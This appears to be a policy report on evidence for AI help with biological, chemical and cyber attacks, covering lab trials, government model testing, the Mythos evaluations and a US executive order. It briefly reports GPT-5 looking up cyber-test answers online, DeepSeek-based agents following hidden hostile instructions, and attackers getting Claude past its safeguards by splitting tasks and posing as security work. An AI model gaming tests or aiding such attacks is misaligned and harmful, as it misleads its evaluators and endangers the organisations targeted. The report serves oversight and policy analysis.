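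### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the experiment that both sides of the debate had asked for. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The volunteers worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025. They attempted five tasks that used harmless stand-ins and together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

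The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. They gave participants safety training but no instruction in biology. They registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial the largest and longest in-person randomized trial on AI and biology. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. One was Anthropic's 2024 pilot with eight people. The company saw no improvement from using AI, but everyone did surprisingly well on the tasks, which were fairly basic.

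The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Because so few people in either group succeeded, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the work proved so hard, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an AI model that doubled the odds of success. The trial is fair evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they gave no help.

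The secondary results suggest AI may have helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered beforehand.

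They also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, which weakens this evidence. Anyone who gets far into a task has completed all of its earlier steps, so a few able people can affect many of the comparisons at once.

Both groups of volunteers named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

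The trial was easier than an attacker's task in some ways and harder in others. Its organizers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and volunteers could do the steps separately. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and join the steps into one continuous process, probably in secret. But the volunteers worked half-days for eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas an attacker could take a year. The developers' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

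Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both the volunteers and the models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected most of the laboratory gain not to carry over into attacks. Their estimate of the outbreak risk is a judgement, but it is one of the few attempts to connect an uplift experiment to the harm officials worry about.

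### Why written tests and laboratory results disagree

The usual explanation is that people can know how a procedure works without having the skill to carry it out. Novices also can't always recognize a wrong answer, and they don't know which questions to ask. The written tests avoid this last problem because experts wrote the questions in the right technical terms.

But some of the failures in the Active Site trial had little to do with manual skill. Hong and colleagues recorded that of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task, 56 asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the obstacle. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. They found that many people had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials, and 27 of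 the 60 used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Choosing the materials was desk work, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift.

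The 41% figure is probably too high, because the people who got through the desk work may have been more capable or careful than the rest, and so would have done better in the lab too. Better advice also doesn't guarantee better results. Still, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that the novices were held back by a lack of manual skill that no improvement in chatbots would overcome.

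In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish manual techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be difficult. But more than nine in ten failed to finish the core sequence, so basic skills are easier to learn one at a time than to combine.

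Timing also explains some of the disagreement. The volunteers finished in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the reanalysis of what had gone wrong followed in November. Several generations of models appeared in the meantime. Researchers can rerun a written test on a new model within days, but it may exaggerate what a novice could do. A laboratory trial is more realistic, but its results are out of date by the time an official can cite them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) cites work showing that frontier models can now accurately guide a user through recovering a live, dangerous virus, but the faster tests don't show whether a beginner could follow that guidance.

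Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist with a doctorate. Someone with training can catch a model's mistakes and use it to fill gaps in their knowledge of a neighbouring field. A little help for a trained person could matter more than a lot of help for a beginner whose chance of success is close to zero either way.

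### Developers' trials in 2026

The best public evidence on current models comes from the companies that sell them, particularly Anthropic. Its system cards use two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons and whether a model could replace rare specialists.

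In an early 2026 trial, biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for biologists with only the internet, but none produced a fully workable plan. Anthropic also asked five teams of three non-experts to develop catastrophic biological scenarios with help from Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and the least on acquiring and producing the weapon. Experts found critical gaps in every plan.

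The same system card describes a harmless exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one expert in using AI had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three pairs had a plant-disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The biologists all had doctoral-level training, so neither exercise is evidence about novices. Both suggest that a trained biologist, paired with an expert in using AI, can do good work outside their own field.

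Anthropic also asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave any model a 4. Reviewers found errors of scale, and some doses and yields were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while other users carried them forward. The same problem held back Active Site's novices, who used AI more than a year older than Mythos 5.1.

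Evidence on chemical weapons is more limited. Experts rated Mythos 5's help in chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, and non-experts who used it did significantly better than a group with only the internet. But the model made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as real ones, and its instructions for larger quantities would have required a trained chemist. Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, so one person's opinion can change the conclusion. Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0.

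Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 may cross the lower threshold but not the higher one. In a post about the biology safeguards on another model, Fable 5, it said more bluntly that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The company has mixed incentives, because a frightening result makes its product look powerful but also forces it to add filters that annoy paying scientists. It disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical risks. Government testing of models, a separate line of evidence, is the obvious way to check such claims.

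### Biological design tools and DNA orders

Besides chatbots, biological design tools could also contribute to a weapon. Scientists train these models on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose new molecules. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is the best known. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) treats these tools as a separate threat from chatbots. This makes sense because a chatbot could help beginners do what experts can already do, whereas a design tool could help experts do something new but is of little use to beginners. For example, Transformer's reporter got lost in AlphaFold's search results despite having a doctorate in neuroscience.

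In the most famous demonstration, published in 2022, scientists at a small American drug-discovery company reversed one goal of their software so that it sought out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In six hours it proposed 40,000. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still used that figure to introduce the subject, but added that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are sufficient. The company made none of the molecules, and there was no comparison group, so the demonstration didn't measure uplift. It showed that designing a candidate poison had become easy, but the software didn't help with making or using one.

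In March 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded that AI design tools could help create simpler things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because the data to train them didn't exist. General-purpose models have since gained design abilities. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a harmless problem, designing RNA sequences, and the model matched the best of the 57 specialists who had attempted it since 2018. Anthropic calls this kind of skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, and a working virus is much harder to design than a short sequence.

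The division between chatbots and design tools is becoming less useful as AI agents learn to operate the tools themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that an expert can use agents to test far more designs than before. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio built a test of whether coding agents can recreate a biological tool from limited public information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if they can, withholding a dangerous tool may not prevent its misuse. Anyone can already download most design tools. According to Transformer, researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found no sign that developers were more careful with the tools that have more potential for misuse.

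Anyone who designs a dangerous sequence, with or without AI, usually has to obtain the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of known dangerous sequences, but an AI design tool can rewrite a harmful protein so that it looks unfamiliar and might still work. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins had slipped past screening software. The software's makers then updated it. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* puts detection after the update at about 97% and calls it incomplete. The team made none of the proteins, so it didn't establish how many of the redesigned versions would have been harmful. The episode is still fairly encouraging, because defenders found the weakness first and mostly repaired it.

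Anthropic runs a related test, in which a model must design DNA that would pass screening and assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. The company plans to stop reporting the test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

A bigger weakness is that DNA companies don't all have to screen orders, and an attacker who buys from one that doesn't screen has no need for AI to disguise the order. Biden's October 2023 order would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. Trump revoked it, then issued an order that would have extended the requirement to other researchers. The deadline for the new framework passed without one, Transformer reported in early 2026. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. The Belfer Center, a research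 centre at Harvard, describes the lack of binding rules for all private suppliers as a major gap.

### How officials have used the research

Biden's order came before all of the uplift studies described above. It defined a kind of model to look for, one that would make it substantially easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons, without relying on evidence that such a model existed. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to assess the danger. The department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished a 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it in June, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

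By then RAND and OpenAI had published their studies, and neither had found a statistically significant effect. The department nevertheless warned that AI "may" create new risks from attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). This was a reasonable forecast. Later models did help people write better plans, which supports the claim about conceptualizing attacks, but the claim about conducting them went beyond the evidence because nobody had yet run more than a tiny hands-on experiment.

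Other parts of the Department of Homeland Security's report were closer to what researchers knew. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that the department still considered access to a laboratory a hurdle, but worried that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could lower it. The department also expected AI to help defenders and pointed to weaknesses in existing rules on biological and chemical security. Digital Policy Alert's summary adds that developers were testing their own models in different ways.

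The biosecurity section of Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 while Active Site's volunteers were still in the laboratory, said that AI could open new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens. It called for stronger screening of DNA orders and for government evaluations of national security risks. The cautious wording was fair, given the results of written tests that spring. The remedies were also sensible, because screening is useful whether AI's uplift turns out to be large or small. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. But the administration failed to complete the screening rules, which is harder to defend than its statements about the science.

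Members of Congress have varied in how closely they follow the evidence. The evidence easily supports what the 35 House members wrote in May 2026, that models "may acquire" new CBRN capabilities. Representative Ogles went beyond that evidence in June when he claimed that models could help with "the hardest steps". In the Active Site trial, AI gave its clearest help on growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, and no clear help in finishing the two harder ones. Mythos 5's testers likewise reported the least uplift on acquisition and production. Rodriguez and colleagues found mistakes corrected in newer models, which makes Ogles's claim more plausible than it would have been a year earlier, but no published laboratory trial has confirmed it.

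## Government tests of AI models before release

Governments mostly test AI models directly instead of running long trials with volunteers, and they can do so before a model's public release. In the United States, this pre-release testing requires the developer's consent. The results officials have published mostly concern hacking and general ability, with little evidence on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

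### How a test works

The developer first gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists then give the model tasks. The simplest cybersecurity tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A harder test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack in a long sequence of steps. Britain's AISI built one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and works alone until it controls the whole network or uses up its limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testers typically repeat this ten times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

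Test scores need checking because they can be too high or too low. When CAISI examined records of its own cyber tests, it found cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the answer online instead of working it out. AISI has found that models keep making progress as the token budget grows, so an attacker with more money might get better results than the testers did.

The testers compare the model's scores with those of earlier models or with a chosen threshold. They also give their findings to the developer, who can fix weaknesses or strengthen the safeguards. Under CAISI's agreements these improvements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release.

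A score of 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones does not mean a real attack would have a 30% chance of success, because the simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The sample is also small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a precise score would help estimate only one quantity in the expected-harm formula, the chance of success with AI.

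### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's predecessor announced the first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing to five the number of leading American developers that had agreed to testing before and after release. NIST announced that day that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but CAISI has published only a few of them.

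The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. These experts also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group it convenes. Their help matters most when the relevant knowledge is secret, as with warhead design.

The National Nuclear Security Administration has worked directly with AI developers on nuclear risks. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. In preliminary tests it was right 96% of the time. The arrangement is a good example of what only a government can contribute, because the agency could help the company recognize dangerous questions without handing over weapon designs. It is weaker evidence that AI models are dangerous, because the classifier's accuracy doesn't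 measure how much a model would help someone build a bomb.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took a section about the new testing agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. This instability gives developers less reason to rely on CAISI, though they can still share unreleased models with it.

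### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested it. They put the model in an isolated computing environment with a program and its source code, and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where the program might fail and ran it to check. It then either reported that there was no flaw or wrote up the one it had found, with a demonstration. Another copy of the model judged whether the flaw was real and serious. The researchers ran many copies at once, each assigned to a different file.

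Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

An attacker also needs an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw, and Mythos was much further ahead of its predecessor at developing these. The researchers gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned by the model's ability to build pieces of an exploit and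 combine them into a complete attack.

The evidence that Mythos helps non-experts is weaker. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning, but there was no comparison group, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners. It matters more for regulation that Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer could produce a similar model without meaning to.

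Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was withholding the details. It published cryptographic hashes of some of them. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who later sees the document can use the hash to confirm that it existed, unaltered, when the hash was published. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

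The best independent check came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

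AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Luck could easily explain the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones, but it is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because no model had finished Cooling Tower before. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026).

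American testers have said much less publicly about Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April CISA lacked access to the model while some other government agencies were using it.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It also explained that some people had seen little difference from GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

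The evidence that Mythos surpasses older models is weaker for finding flaws than for attacking known ones. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of usage for finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. An official who calls Mythos a leap in attacking known flaws has good evidence, but nobody has made the equal-cost comparison with older models needed to support a similar claim about finding new ones.

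### How the result changed White House policy

In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won "by building" and not by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Mythos made that position harder to maintain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which risky models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

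Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration cancelled a signing ceremony planned for May 21, and the order Trump signed on June 2 gave the government 30 days with a model instead of the 90 in an earlier draft. Both versions were voluntary.

Mythos probably explains the order's timing and focus on hacking better than it explains the interest in testing. CAISI was already testing models before the announcement. The White House cyber office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead testing of AI that government bodies use, and one source told Axios that work on the plan had begun before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

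### What Executive Order 14409 says

Section 2 of the order, which covers defence, gave agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting military, intelligence and civilian government systems, and to set up the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House budget office also had 30 days to look for grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, and the government's personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

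Section 3 directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

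The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development would qualify, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early to strengthen their defences. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. Many descriptions of the order wrongly say 30 days before public release. If the framework had existed in April and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have had access to Mythos for up to a month before the first companies received it.

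Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials keep their powers under other laws, and ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model too long or leaked its details. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers.

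The benchmark covers only cyber capability. The order does not mention CBRN weapons, and testing for those dangers still depends on CAISI's separate agreements. This narrow scope is odd if the aim is to prevent the worst harm, since the argument for regulation is strongest for biological weapons. It makes more sense as a response to Mythos, where officials had a demonstrated capability and a way to score it.

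Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the scores don't show which one is right. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July 2026 four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. A threshold of one success would cover all four, which the public already uses. A threshold of six would cover only the best, and might miss a model that succeeds less often but that a patient attacker could run a hundred times. The choice depends on how much delay for honest users is acceptable in exchange for more protection, which is a political judgement as much as a technical one.

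The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that government-contracted research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. Their review would take extra time, but it would allow a real check without publishing anything secret.

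### The withheld framework

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was finished. The next day it went over the document with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, and said it would not publish it. The attending companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). They could not photograph or scan the document and were essentially working from memory afterwards.

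Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people at or near those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models. Testing a model at that stage is more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves less time to correct a problem.

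Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies still didn't know how to begin the process, who would review their models or what exactly counted as a covered frontier model. One source said, roughly, that developers know when they are making one. The framework also had no procedure for telling the public about incidents a model causes before release, although OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July.

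The government has offered little justification for the secrecy. The order classifies the cyber benchmark, and the threshold is also secret, but the order doesn't classify the framework. When Axios raised this, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government may indeed withhold unclassified material, but the official's reply gave no reason for doing so. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

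Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 to ask him to release the framework. They included the progressive groups Public Citizen and Demand Progress, the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the free-market R Street Institute. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of a process that could deny the public access to a model. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories, and said that Congress needed to see the rules while it was writing its own. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished the next day.

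The coalition has the stronger argument on procedure. There is a decent case for hiding the test questions, because developers could train their models on them, and perhaps for hiding the threshold. That case doesn't extend to rules about who gets early access, how long a review lasts or how a company applies. Secrecy may even undermine the scheme, because companies that were not briefed may not volunteer for a review they know too little about. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports this concern in the industry.

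Analysts also disagree about whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. CSIS judged in June that the order might change little, since the main developers already had agreements with CAISI. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can no longer safely refuse. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released the model widely in July after the administration approved. CSIS wrote before these events, which support the idea that a request now carries a threat, although OpenAI might also have agreed for its own reasons. A company also has nothing to challenge in court when the government only makes a request.

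British testers have less leverage. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were not going to give Britain's AISI their new models, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. AISI had run the most informative public test of Mythos, so outsiders stood to lose its published results as well as its testing.

### CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models

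CAISI has been more open about Chinese models, publishing reports with scores that outsiders can learn from. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But it published results on a Chinese model in July.

CAISI's first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in the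 material they were given, and in simulations they sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The jailbreak figures are useful to a business choosing a model, but they don't measure how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. It got there with a method from school testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In this case the students are models. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

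chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the date when American models reached DeepSeek V4's level.

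The single figure hides a lot of variation, as some of the scores that CAISI (2026) published make clear.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was far behind American models in hacking, where CAISI estimated its score from a sample of the tasks, but nearly level with them in science and mathematics. DeepSeek's own report, which used different tests, put the model about level with American ones that were only two months old. CAISI has a good defense against the suspicion that it chose tests to flatter American companies, because it committed to its list beforehand and some of the tests were not public, so no developer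 could easily have trained on them. But the eight-month figure is an average over five subjects, none of which is help with making weapons. An official who cites it to show how long America's lead in dangerous capabilities will last is claiming more than the figure supports.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the eight-month American lead might have disappeared. CAISI and AISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability and published their results within a week. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models, with their safeguards disabled, reached step 28.5. The best American models were also able to run arbitrary code by exploiting an average of 20 out of 41 known flaws in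 the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any of them.

Even so, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos in April. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on July 27. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the test, whereas the public versions of the American models have their safeguards switched on. The White House framework excludes open models, and according to Axios's sources it says explicitly that nothing in it restricts them after release. Defenders can use a government test of a model like Kimi K3 to learn roughly what to prepare for. On these results, the owners of small, poorly protected networks had less than four months between the first model that could take over such a network and one that anyone could download.

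## Recorded cyberattacks and attempts to misuse AI for weapons

By December 2026, the public record of attackers using AI outside experiments was much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Hackers had used AI to break into governments and companies on several continents. Anthropic had published five cases of research that raised concerns about biological weapons, but it had not accused any of the scientists of intending harm. Developers had also disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents during tests, though nobody had meant to attack the victims.

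### Espionage and theft with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the attackers got into "a handful" of their targets. People supervised the campaign and built the software that coordinated it, while Claude did roughly 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the job into small tasks and pretending to be fixing security flaws.

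The 80 to 90% figure measures labour saved and doesn't show how many of the break-ins would have failed without Claude. Claude ran open-source hacking tools that skilled people could have run themselves, and a state can afford to hire them.

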